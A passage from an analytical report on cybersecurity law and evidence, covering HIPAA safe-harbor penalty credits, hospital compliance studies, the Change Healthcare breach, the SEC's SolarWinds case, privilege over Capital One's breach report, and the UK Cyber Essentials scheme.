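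An organization that proves it had such practices may get a smaller fine, an early end to an audit, or milder terms in a settlement with HHS. The law requires HHS only to consider the evidence and sets no minimum reduction. HHS may not increase a fine because an organization lacked these practices. HHS started no audits in 2024, according to its report to Congress, so the prospect of a shorter audit was little incentive that year.

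The law does not mention private suits. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so they usually bring negligence or contract claims under state law. A hospital in Ohio may be able to use the safe harbor against a negligence claim, but in most other states its compliance is only evidence of due care. Curtiss cites a count in which 43 of the 58 data breach suits filed in 2021 were against health care organizations.

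A hospital can also face both kinds of proceeding over one attack. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) describes how Lehigh Valley Health Network settled a class action over a February 2023 attack with ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. The network then had to settle separately with HHS, in an agreement announced in October 2026.

### How HHS has applied the law

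HHS's *Considerations for Implementing the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* (2022), a request for public comment, interpreted "in place" to require an organization to show that staff used its security practices actively and consistently throughout the 12-month period. Adopting and documenting the practices is not enough. HHS also noted that the statute does not specify when the 12 months begin.

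That gap turned out to matter a great deal. Three penalty notices from 2024 show how HHS counted the period.

| Organization | Breach | When it offered evidence of its practices | Penalty before credit | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providence Medical Institute | February–March 2018 | October 2021 | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Gulf Coast Pain Consultants | September 2018–February 2019 | July 2024 | $1,400,000 | $1,190,000 |
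| Children's Hospital Colorado | July 2017 and April 2020 | July and August 2021 | $548,265 | $548,265 |

Providence, a physicians' group in Southern California, bought an orthopedic practice in 2016 and was slow to move it onto Providence's network. According to HHS's *Providence Medical Institute Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024), the same attacker hit the practice with ransomware on three consecutive Sundays. The practice used obsolete operating systems, and its staff shared logins that gave everyone administrator access. Nobody changed the stolen passwords after the first or second attack. The attacks exposed the data of 85,000 people.

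HHS nevertheless cut the penalty by 20% because Providence showed in October 2021 that it had followed the 405(d) practices for the previous 12 months, a period that began more than two years after the last attack. HHS cannot penalize violations more than six years old, so the penalty covered only violations that had continued after the attacks.

The gap was longer at Gulf Coast, a chain of pain clinics. A contractor who stopped working for the company in August 2018 got into its records three times over the next six months and saw the data of about 34,310 people. Gulf Coast had no procedure for removing the access of people who left, and it did not complete a proper risk analysis until September 2022. HHS cut the penalty by 15% for practices the company demonstrated in July 2024, more than five years after the breach ended. HHS did not explain in either notice how it chose the percentage.

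The credit gives organizations a reasonable incentive to improve during a long investigation, but it is not evidence of due care at the time of the breach. If Providence's patients sued, a jury should give the 20% reduction no weight in deciding whether Providence had taken due care.

HHS did look beyond paperwork when it refused to give Children's Hospital Colorado any credit, because the hospital's evidence did not show that it had the practices in place. When HHS asked again in 2022, the hospital only referred to its earlier answers. According to the law firm Saul Ewing's summary, *Two CMPs and One Settlement Close Out 2024 HIPAA Enforcement*, HHS then imposed the penalties on both the hospital and Gulf Coast.

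The small sums also limit the incentive. HHS calculated the hospital's penalty for exposing 10,840 people's data at $1,379 each, or about $14.9 million, but an annual cap reduced it to $100,000, about $9 per person. Providence's credit was worth $60,000, which would not pay for much of a security program.

### The stalled rewrite

In January 2025 HHS proposed a much more specific rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). It would make nearly all safeguards mandatory, ending most of the distinction between required and addressable safeguards. Organizations would have to encrypt patient data and use multi-factor login, with limited exceptions. *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*, HHS's page about the proposal, gives as reasons the rise in breaches and attacks and the deficiencies that investigators kept finding.

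The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) describes opposition from a coalition of more than 100 health care organizations. HHS has since moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. The existing Security Rule remains in force.

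Even the stricter draft leaves some standards undefined. It would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations," without naming the sources. The EHR Association is a trade group for makers of health records software. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that organizations would have to guess what compliance means, and proposes that HHS name the 405(d) practices. But the 405(d) program, by its own account, last updated its main publications in 2023, so naming its practices would hold hospitals to aging advice unless HHS revived the program.

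### Compliance and breaches in 243 hospitals

It is hard to tell whether compliance prevents breaches, because a breach may also change how compliant a hospital believes it is. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, tried to separate the two effects with data from 243 hospitals. They used simultaneous equations, in which breaches depend on compliance in one equation and compliance depends on breaches in another.

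The results varied with operational maturity, roughly how well established a hospital's security operations were. Compliance significantly improved actual security in immature hospitals but had no effect in mature ones. Breaches lowered compliance only in mature hospitals.

Kwon and Johnson infer that mature hospitals are more likely to be motivated by security itself, and immature ones by compliance. That makes sense. An experienced security team would probably review a hospital's logs even if no rule required it, so complying mostly adds paperwork. A hospital without one may do its first serious risk analysis only because a regulator requires it.

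The study measured "perceived compliance," which depends on a hospital's view of itself. *Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry* (Kwon and Johnson, 2012), a related survey of 204 hospitals, also used perceived compliance with HIPAA and other rules. A mature hospital that suffers a breach may rate itself lower afterward, as card companies may have done in the Ponemon survey. The mature hospitals were also only part of a sample of 243, so the study could have missed a modest benefit among them.

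The finding about hospitals with immature security is some of the better evidence for laws like Ohio's, which are mainly meant to get companies without a security program to start one. The same reward would add little security at hospitals with mature programs.

Compliance could be good evidence of security even if it prevents nothing at mature hospitals, because the more careful of them might both comply more often and suffer fewer breaches. A court could then learn something from a hospital's compliance record, although a legislature would gain nothing by making every hospital comply.

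### What changed after hospitals attested

A later study examined a formal attestation, an organization's own statement that it meets a standard. From 2011 the federal government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested to "meaningful use" of them, which included answering yes to a question about security. *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide from the records vendor SOAPware, reproduces the question for individual professionals in Stage 1, the program's first phase. Those professionals had to attest that they had conducted or reviewed a risk analysis, installed necessary updates and corrected the deficiencies they identified. The 2019 instructions for hospitals from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, are nearly identical.

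*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared hospitals that attested to Stage 1 with hospitals that did not. Hospitals that attested early may have been larger, richer or better run, so the study used matching. In matching, a researcher estimates each hospital's probability of attesting from its known characteristics, then pairs hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not.

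The second step, difference-in-differences, compares how each group changed. Suppose 100 attesting hospitals have 10 breaches in the year before attestation and 7 in the year after, while their matched partners go from 9 to 8. Breaches fell by 3 in the attesting group and by 1 in the matched group, so the estimated effect is 2 fewer breaches per 100 hospitals. Subtracting the partners' change removes trends that affect everyone, such as a general rise in hacking. The method also removes any fixed difference between the groups.

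The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without attestation. That would be wrong if, say, many hospitals hired a new head of security in the year they attested.

The effects depended on the kind of breach:

| Kind of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Accidental internal, such as a misdirected file | More | Fewer |
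| Malicious internal, such as an employee stealing records | No link found | No link found |

The result for external breaches is consistent with a single round of repairs. Staff find unpatched servers during a risk analysis and patch them, which leaves less to fix at the next year's attestation. Attestation made no difference to malicious internal breaches, perhaps because employees who steal records often have a legitimate login.

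The early rise in accidental breaches is harder to explain. Staff may have made more mistakes while learning a new records system, or hospitals may have noticed more of the mistakes already being made because someone had started to check. Either explanation fits a later decline, since staff would gain experience or hospitals would fix the problems they found.

Attestation also covered much more than security, since hospitals had to put electronic records into use. The estimates therefore combine the effects of all the requirements and cannot isolate that of the security question. Still, the study is better evidence than the card industry's survey because it follows hospitals over time and has a comparison group. It finds some benefit from an attestation that hospitals made themselves.

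### Breaches that nobody notices

A hospital can report only the breaches it discovers, so better monitoring can raise the reported count even while security improves. Suppose 1,000 hospitals suffer 200 breaches a year and discover 40% of them, reporting 80. A new security program then prevents a quarter of the breaches, leaving 150, and raises the discovery rate to 60%, so the hospitals now report 90. A researcher working from the public list would see a 12.5% increase and conclude that the program did harm.

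Neither difference-in-differences nor matching solves this problem, because the two groups of hospitals were similar before the program began, but the program then changed detection in only one of them.

Before the breach, Gulf Coast had no procedure for regularly reviewing its system logs, and it took nearly six months to discover the contractor's access. If it had never discovered the access, it would have had a clean record on the public list. In all three penalty notices, HHS refused to treat the absence of earlier investigations as evidence of compliance.

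The bias varies with the kind of breach. Ransomware is hard to miss because the attackers lock the files and demand money, whereas an employee who looks up a neighbor's test results may never be caught. The finding on external breaches is therefore probably more reliable than the two on internal ones, although hackers who only copy data can also go unnoticed.

The legal definition of a breach also affects the count. A hospital that loses a properly encrypted laptop generally doesn't have to report it, so encryption can reduce reported breaches without reducing thefts. Leaving out these thefts distorts the count less than it seems to, because thieves who can't read the data do patients little harm. But a falling count doesn't necessarily mean fewer intrusions or fewer careless staff.

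Each breach is also a single entry on the public list, whether it involved 600 records or 60 million, so the list gives little sense of scale unless researchers weight entries by the number of people affected.

### Buying security tools and using them

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They found that adopting more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches.

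They explain this by distinguishing substantive adopters, which build security into daily work, from symbolic adopters, which acquire it largely to look legitimate. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups with different patterns of breach risk. The hospitals it classed as symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, faith-based or nonacademic, and to belong to smaller health systems. Security spending was more effective among the substantive adopters, though the benefits took time to appear.

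Angst and colleagues inferred symbolic adoption from a hospital's characteristics and its breach record, without observing whether staff used the tools. A small hospital might therefore be classed as a symbolic adopter because it lacked people to run the software, not because it wanted to impress anyone. The result is the same for a patient, but the difference matters to a court, because the understaffed hospital may have done what it could with the resources it had.

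This study is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 one. Angst and colleagues found that small, older hospitals got less from security technology, while Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals with immature security operations got more from compliance. These findings are in tension if small, older hospitals tend to have immature security operations, but both can be true. A hospital may own monitoring software that nobody looks at until a rule requires someone to review the logs. Neither study tested that explanation, and they measured different things. In both, the same outward evidence, a purchase or a claim of compliance, went with different results in different hospitals.

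### Change Healthcare

The largest health care breach on record happened because a safeguard that the company already required was missing. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal, and nine days later they released ransomware. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country struggled to process prescriptions and bills. Curtiss reports that the breach affected about 190 million people.

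That May, UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told a Senate committee that company policy required multi-factor login on all systems reachable from outside. The server the attackers used did not have it. UnitedHealth had bought Change in October 2022 and, he said, was still upgrading Change's older technology.

Such gaps are easy to miss in an audit. A company with multi-factor login on 999 of 1,000 outside-facing servers could truthfully report 99.9% coverage. An assessor who checked 50 servers at random would have a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. But an attacker can try a stolen password wherever it might work, and needs only one server that accepts it.

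Children's Hospital Colorado had a similar gap in 2017. Its help desk had switched off the second login factor on one doctor's email account and failed to turn it back on, and the resulting breach exposed the data of 3,370 children. In the 2020 breach, the second factor was working, but two employees each approved a login request they had not started, which let the intruders in. Checking that the control was switched on would have caught the 2017 failure but not the 2020 one.

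In a negligence suit, Change's policy could help the claimants more than the company. The company would struggle to argue under Hand's formula that the safeguard cost too much when its own policy already required it for every such server. The better defense is that a careful company can overlook one machine while absorbing a large acquisition. To support it, UnitedHealth would need evidence that it inventoried the servers it had acquired, scanned for any that accepted a password alone, and set a deadline for fixing them. Sixteen months had passed since the purchase, which was ample time to search for unprotected servers, even if replacing all the old technology would have taken longer.

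## Security records as evidence: SolarWinds and Capital One

UnitedHealth would need internal records to show that it had searched Change Healthcare's servers for missing safeguards. But a list of weaknesses also helps a claimant prove that managers knew about a problem and did not fix it. Two lawsuits made companies more aware of that risk. In one, the federal government used SolarWinds' own security assessments to accuse it of fraud. In the other, a court ordered Capital One to give its customers' lawyers an outside firm's report on how a hacker got in.

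### SolarWinds' public claim and its internal scores

SolarWinds sells software that organizations use to monitor their networks. Attackers reached FireEye through SolarWinds in 2020. Hackers backed by the Russian government had put malicious code into Orion, its main product, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent the code to more than 18,000 customers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices*, the hackers then broke into a much smaller number of them, including dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies.

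The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) accused them of misleading investors about the company's security, which would have been illegal even without an attack. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds posted on its website in late 2017. In it, the company claimed it "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework with layered security controls." More specifically, it claimed, among other things, to enforce complex passwords and limit access to sensitive data to people who needed it.

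Meanwhile, Brown's team was scoring the company against the framework on a scale from 0 to 5. A 0 meant that the team had no evidence of a control or had not assessed it, and a 1 meant an inconsistent or improvised approach. The SEC quoted several internal assessments:

| Date | What staff assessed | Results the SEC quoted |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Areas of the framework, in three business units | 0 or 1 for staff training and 1 for data security in every unit |
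| October 2018 | About 100 controls in each of the three units | More than 25 scores of 0 and more than 50 of 1 |
| June 2019 | 325 controls from NIST 800-53, the more detailed catalog | 21 in place, 198 not in place, 106 needing review |
| 2019 | Summary scores for senior executives | 1 for authentication and identity management |

The October 2018 assessment came a few weeks before SolarWinds sold shares to the public. One of the assessment's zero scores was for detecting malicious code in the cloud business.

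The second detailed assessment looks worse than the first. In October 2018, up to three quarters of roughly 300 scores were above 1. Eight months later, staff found only 6% of the 325 controls in place. This is probably partly because the second assessment had a different purpose, which was to work out what it would take to certify certain products under the federal FedRAMP program. The SEC replied that many of the 325 controls concerned the whole organization, and that SolarWinds' chief information officer had testified to using the catalog for the framework scores too.

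For a negligence claim, one engineer's warning would be more useful than any of the scores. In June 2018 he warned that people could connect to the company's private network from devices it did not manage. He later said an intruder could exploit this unnoticed "until it's too late." The SEC alleged that the attackers got in this way in January 2019. If so, SolarWinds had seven months' notice of the specific weakness.

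### Following a framework and meeting its controls

SolarWinds answered that whether it met NIST 800-53 had nothing to do with whether it followed the Cybersecurity Framework. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, also insisted that the company had appropriate controls before the attack, as Tech Newsday reported in *SolarWinds allegedly misled public on its security before Sunburst cyberattack*.

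SolarWinds' argument about the NIST framework had merit. Following the framework means planning improvements, and NIST sets no passing score. A company that rates itself regularly and records its zero scores is using the framework as NIST intended. On this reading, the SEC's exhibits supported SolarWinds' claim that it followed the framework.

But on this reading, customers also learned almost nothing from the claim. If a company that scores 0 for detecting malicious code can truthfully make the same claim as one that scores 5, the claim's likelihood ratio is close to 1. SolarWinds had also mentioned "layered security controls," and a customer would naturally assume they existed.

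The company had a commercial reason to be vague. In 2017 Brown warned colleagues that they would lose business without suitable answers to customers' security questionnaires, and staff later used the Security Statement to answer those questionnaires. An employee who saw a draft of the statement called it "aspirational," and in January 2018 a manager passed on feedback that "we don't do some of the things" in its section on software development. SolarWinds could have written that it used the framework to assess itself and was still closing gaps, but that would have won fewer customers.

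If a company raised Ohio's safe harbor defense, the same scores would show that it had assessed its risks, which is part of conforming to the framework. But they could also defeat the defense if the company's written program required controls that its own staff had scored as missing.

### The 2024 ruling and the end of the case

On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case. According to Cooley's *Federal Court Dismisses Bulk of SEC’s Complaint Against SolarWinds in Cyberattack Case*, he dismissed three of the five claims against the company and three of the seven against Brown. Engelmayer rejected the claims about the company's SEC filings, including its general warnings about cyberattacks and its first announcement of the breach. He also rejected the SEC's use of a law on "internal accounting controls," which he read as covering financial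 records, not cybersecurity. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) described this as curtailing the agency's authority.

The fraud claims about the Security Statement survived against both defendants. Engelmayer did not decide whether the statement was false, because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss. According to Mondaq's *SEC v. SolarWinds Update*, he found that the SEC had adequately alleged a misleading "overall portrait," because the defendants knew that access controls and passwords had scored poorly in the NIST assessments and internal audits.

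The National Law Review counts the framework claim among the surviving misstatements, whereas Mondaq's summary of the ruling emphasizes passwords and access. Under either reading, the low scores helped the SEC show what managers knew when they described the company's security to the public.

In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. The SEC instead dropped the case on November 20, 2025, on terms that prevent it from bringing the same claims again. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed the decision to "the exercise of its discretion." McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) pointed out that the SEC did not explain in the filing what had changed since July. Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds*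 noted that the agency's new enforcement director signed the filing herself and that the defendants gave up any claim to their legal fees.

Ramakrishna took the dismissal as confirmation that his team had "acted with integrity throughout," according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. But no court tried the allegations, so the case does not establish when a company may claim to follow NIST's framework.

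American Banker also reported industry fears that the SEC's approach would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. That concern is reasonable, since some of the most damaging documents came from employees trying to get problems fixed. Still, the surviving claims depended on a mismatch between the company's internal records and its public statement. A company can avoid such a mismatch by making its public statement accurate or, unfortunately, by keeping fewer records.

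### Privilege and the Capital One report

In an American civil suit, each side can normally demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. Two protections limit what a company must hand over after a breach. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. It can extend to a consultant whose help the lawyer needs. Work-product protection covers documents prepared because of a current or reasonably likely lawsuit. A claimant can sometimes overcome this protection by showing a substantial need for the information and no practical way to get it elsewhere.

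To secure these protections, a breached company usually had its outside lawyers hire the technical investigators. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* says this arrangement once went largely unquestioned because few breaches led to lawsuits. Capital One did this in July 2019, after a hacker stole the data of about 100 million customers. It retained the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two signed an agreement with Mandiant, FireEye's investigation business, under which Mandiant would work at the lawyers' direction and send them its report.

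Customers sued and asked for the report, and Capital One claimed work-product protection. A magistrate judge ordered the company to hand it over in May 2020. The next month, Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In re Capital One*. He applied a test with two parts:

1. Litigation was a real likelihood, and not merely a possibility, when the investigators created the document.
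2. They would not have created it in essentially the same form without the prospect of litigation.

The report easily passed the first part. Capital One had the burden of proof on the second and failed to meet it. The company had used Mandiant since 2015, and a work order from January 2019 already covered incident response, forensic analysis and a final report. The agreement signed after the breach listed the same services, and the main change was that Mandiant would answer to Debevoise.

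The way Capital One paid Mandiant and shared its report also pointed to a business purpose. Capital One had paid the retainer from a fund for "business critical" expenses. It paid the later fees from its cybersecurity budget and relabeled them as legal expenses that December, according to Willkie (2020). The report went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the company's accountant.

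Trenga's conclusion seems right on these facts, because Capital One had arranged for such a report before it had any lawsuit to prepare for. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) shows that courts applying the legal test have treated security recommendations, close work with technical staff and wide distribution as signs of a business purpose. But these features also make a report useful for preventing the next breach, so a company is most likely to be able to protect a report from disclosure when the report does little for its security.

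Capital One objected that companies would stop keeping investigators on call, or would hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. Trenga replied that they could use separate vendors, teams or work orders for the legal investigation. Target had run two investigations after its 2013 breach, and a court protected the one meant for its lawyers. But Target needed a second investigation anyway because the card networks required one. Most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said running two investigations was not common.

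Several courts have since ordered companies to produce similar reports, although a Maryland judge protected IBM's work for Marriott in 2021. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) notes that lawyers at Greenberg Traurig now advise companies to assume privilege will not cover their communications with investigators. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) still recommends hiring investigators through outside counsel, for work that differs from the investigators' routine services. It also warns that circulating a report widely can weaken its protection.

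Security records from before a breach rarely qualify for either protection. The health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, but a court found that they were normal business functions even though lawyers had supervised them. A consultant's work for the restaurant chain Arby's did qualify, because Arby's had hired the consultant only to help its lawyer judge compliance with the payment card standard. Assessments like SolarWinds' would therefore usually be available to claimants whose suits reached discovery.

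### Reports that nobody writes

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report on a breach. About half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups."

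The Capital One ruling appears to have sped up this change. One lawyer recalled that about 75% of his cases produced written reports before the ruling, and at least 75% now produced none. Woods, Böhme and colleagues also found, in a companion paper, that lawyers advise investigators not to put repair steps in writing.

Lawyers gave two main reasons for leaving out recommendations. Recommendations can make a report look like ordinary security work, which weakens its protection. They can also hurt the client later. If investigators list nine improvements, the company makes three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list is strong evidence for the claimant.

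The lawyers' caution is only partly self-serving. Early theories about a breach are often wrong, and some recommendations are standard lists that investigators use to sell further services. Many lawyers also thought companies could get the same advice orally.

Investigators mostly disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client that needs to block them. When staff who heard the advice leave, the company loses it. A technology director also has no written recommendation from an outside expert to help persuade senior managers to pay for repairs. These objections are convincing for complicated repairs, but a company can probably remember a simple one, such as turning on a second login factor, without a written report.

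The study found much less effect on assessments made before a breach. A calculation suggests why. Suppose a written assessment would cut a company's chance of a breach in the coming year from 3% to 2%, and a breach would cost the company $5 million. The assessment would save the company $50,000 on average. Suppose also that the document would add $1 million to the settlement if customers sued over a breach.

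Before any breach, the chance of such a suit that year is at most 2%, so the document's expected legal cost is at most $20,000 and the company should write it. After a breach, the chance might be 50%. The expected cost is then $500,000, and a company that considers only its own money will not write the document. But the extra $1 million would go to people the company had harmed, so it is not a loss to society.

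This finding also bears on Utah's rule that a risk assessment does not count as actual notice of a threat. The rule protects assessments made before a breach, and there was little sign in the interviews that fear of lawsuits stops companies from writing things down at that stage. Utah may therefore be giving up good evidence of carelessness for a small gain in candor. A few lawyers did say, however, that they toned down alarming assessments, and one had told investigators to leave a bad assessment in draft.

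Selective reporting also distorts the records that survive. Several lawyers said they were more likely to request a report when the client's security had been good. Suppose that 40 of 100 breached companies had been careful and 60 careless. If lawyers request reports for 24 of the careful companies and six of the careless ones, an insurer that reads all 30 reports will find that 80% of the companies in them were careful, although the true figure for all 100 is 40%.

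The interviews cannot establish how common these practices are nationwide. The researchers recruited many participants through law firms and investigators that work with cyber insurers, and did not interview companies' own general counsel. They also did not check whether companies without written reports had more breaches later. But the lawyers' accounts are fairly credible, because the lawyers had little reason to exaggerate a practice that reflects poorly on them.

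Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for all work done in response to a breach, which a company would keep even if it shared the results with insurers or regulators. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence, such as server logs. The exchange is sensible because investigators could write candidly and claimants would still get evidence. The disclosure duty is essential, since a broad privilege alone would make it easier for careless companies to hide what went wrong.

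### Symbolic compliance

Companies also create some records readily because they look like compliance. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, explained how this happens in her book *Working Law* (2016), which concerns American employers and civil rights. Her theory describes a sequence:

1. Legislators pass a vague rule. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not fully define it or tell employers how to prevent it.
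2. Employers respond with visible structures, such as written policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Lawyers and personnel managers promote these as protection against lawsuits.
3. The structures spread until they seem to be what any responsible employer has. Managers run them to suit the business, so a grievance officer may treat a complaint of discrimination as a personality clash.
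4. Judges, who also need something concrete to go on, begin to accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they work.

Employers thus help write the standard that courts apply to them. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity," meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to govern. She and her colleagues read about 1,000 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time. This reasonably supports the last step, although a judge may not discuss a policy's quality simply because the claimant never challenged it.

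Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws are often vague too, and companies respond with privacy officers, impact assessments and written policies. Waldman argues that these symbols are replacing real protection for users. He worries in part that companies and their compliance staff decide what the law requires in practice, and may define it as paperwork that leaves the product unchanged.

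Data security fits the first three steps well. "Reasonable security" is vague, and companies have responded with frameworks, security officers and documents like SolarWinds' statement. The evidence for the fourth step is mixed. Judge Kyle accepted Brazos's written policies in the Guin case without asking whether they should have required encryption, much as Edelman would predict. But Judge Lynch ruled against a bank that had a risk assessment and a recognized security package, because its safeguards worked badly in practice. Ohio's legislature made a written program part of a complete defense without waiting for judges to defer.

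Supporters of written programs reply that writing things down forces a company to look for weaknesses, and that a company can't fix weaknesses it hasn't found. The research on hospitals partly supports both sides, since compliance improved security where security operations were immature, but buying more technology did not by itself reduce breaches. SolarWinds' scores support the claim that written programs make a company look for weaknesses, because Brown's team found serious gaps by working through the framework. The scores reached senior executives in 2019.

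Fixing the gaps was harder. An internal SolarWinds form from September 2020 included a warning that the previous month had turned up more security problems than the engineers could resolve. The company had a real program for finding weaknesses but too few people to act on the results. Edelman's theory doesn't fit this case very well, because nobody inside the company was pretending that all was fine. If the SEC was right, the company misled outsiders about its security.

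A court can learn more from a series of assessments than from any single one. In a symbolic program, the same findings will keep coming back instead of disappearing and being replaced by new ones, as they should in a program that works. The share of NIST 800-53 controls that SolarWinds staff marked as completely unmet was almost the same in April 2021 as in 2019. That comparison may be unfair, because the company would have had little reason to add some of the controls if it had given up on certifying the products involved. Its trouble with access controls is harder to excuse, because the SEC quoted internal presentations that raised the problem in June 2017, August 2019, March 2020 and October 2020.

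## Cyber Essentials: a short list of controls checked against insurance claims

SolarWinds could claim to follow NIST's framework despite its low scores because the framework has no passing mark. To pass Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme launched in June 2014, an organization must have five kinds of technical control in place, whatever its own view of the risks, and an outside assessor must accept its answers. Officials cite insurance claims as proof that the scheme works.

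### Five controls and two levels

The scheme began with CESG, the forerunner of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), a post by NCSC's head of industry assurance, CESG investigated attacks on several large organizations. It judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing:

- **Firewalls:** block unwanted traffic between the internet and the organization's network.
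- **Secure configuration:** change default passwords and switch off services nobody needs.
- **User access control:** give people only the access their work requires.
- **Malware protection:** stop malicious software from running.
- **Security update management:** install fixes for known flaws.

Outside experts suggested many more controls. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that officials assessed each suggestion against a single threat, an attacker on the internet using publicly known tools, and kept the original five controls. They also recognized that a longer list would be harder and more expensive to meet. The scheme therefore does not cover advanced, targeted attacks.

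The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Britain's technology department (DSIT) commissioned from a research firm, describes the scheme as prescriptive rather than risk-based. Organizations interviewed for the evaluation described a 14-day patching deadline that applies to everyone in the scheme. Under Ohio's act, by contrast, a company chooses its own patching deadline and may be safer in court with a loose one.

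For the basic certificate, an organization completes an online self-assessment, has someone at board level sign it off, and submits supporting documents. An assessor from one of more than 340 licensed firms reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organization's systems. Certificates last a year. The average cost, including putting the controls in place, ranges from £1,894 for organizations with fewer than 10 staff to £31,459 for those with 250 or more.

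In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organizations held a Cyber Essentials certificate, and 9,905 of them also held Cyber Essentials Plus. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that this was fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible organizations. But most of those are tiny, and in 2023 the scheme had certified 30.8% of large businesses and 0.2% of those with fewer than 10 staff.

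### Two hundred flaws, assessed on paper

The best-known test of the five controls, the government-funded study *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), was done on paper, without any attacks. Such, Vidler and colleagues drew 200 flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014, replacing any that did not suit the study. They interviewed four small firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hotels, and modeled each firm's network. They then worked out which flaws applied to each firm and judged whether the controls would deal with them.

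*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues on the same research, reported that 137 of the flaws applied to at least one firm.

| Effect of the five controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 that applied to a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 131 | 95 |
| Partly mitigated | 61 | 40 |
| Not mitigated | 8 | 2 |

The controls at least partly mitigated 98.5% of the relevant flaws, but fully mitigated only 69%. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, even a firm that installed updates immediately would be exposed until the manufacturer released a fix.

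DSIT cites this research as showing that the controls mitigated 99% of the 200 flaws and that none were mitigated without them. The 99% figure is wrong, since the share for all 200 is 96% even including flaws that were only partly mitigated. The second claim depends on an unrealistic comparison, because the hotel firm already had automatic updates and antivirus software. The researchers must have ignored these to conclude that it had no protection without the scheme.

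Even the correct percentages measure the share of flaws the controls could fix, not the share of real attacks they would stop. Such and colleagues assumed almost perfect use of the controls and left out phishing, dishonest staff and targeted attacks. They also counted every flaw equally, whereas criminals may use a few flaws heavily and ignore the rest. If attackers used only four of the 137 flaws, equally often, and those four included the two that the controls could not fix, the controls would fail against half of the attacks.

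*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 45 real breaches from 50 incident reports supplied by a security company; the other five reports lacked enough detail. For each breach, it drew a tree of the events that led to the damage and marked where a control could have stopped them. It concluded that the five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the start, but that once intruders were further inside, organizations often also needed backups, monitoring or staff awareness, which are not among the five.

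This is better evidence that the list covers the right weaknesses, because criminals had exploited them. But the researchers judged each case with hindsight, and a sample of only breaches can't show how often certified organizations avoid being breached.

### From 60% to 92%

Officials rely on insurance for that. IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, says in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that a certified organization can opt into free cyber insurance if it is based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, has annual turnover under £20 million and has certified its whole operation. The policy pays up to £25,000.

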